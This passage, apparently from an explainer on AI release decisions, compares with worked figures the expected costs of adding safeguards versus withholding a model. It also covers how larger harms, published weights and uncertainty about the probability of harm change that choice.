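Suppose that L is $10 billion, that safeguards cost $50 million and prevent 80% of the harm, and that holding the model back costs $2 billion and prevents all of it. The safeguards are worthwhile if p is above about 0.6%. Holding the model back is worthwhile, compared with doing nothing, only if p is above 20%. A developer who puts p at 5% should therefore add the safeguards and release the model. This may be why a finding of "cannot rule out" often leads developers to add safeguards but rarely to cancel a release.

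The answer changes if the possible harm is much larger. If L is $1 trillion, a 5% chance leaves an expected harm of $10 billion even with the safeguards in place, and holding the model back becomes cheaper. Publishing the weights also changes the answer, because users can remove the safeguards, which moves r towards zero.

The hardest number to estimate is p. Test results and margins don't produce a probability, and two careful teams could reasonably disagree by a factor of ten. That disagreement often won't change the decision on a cheap safeguard, since both estimates may be above 0.6%, but it matters a great deal for expensive or irreversible decisions, such as publishing weights.
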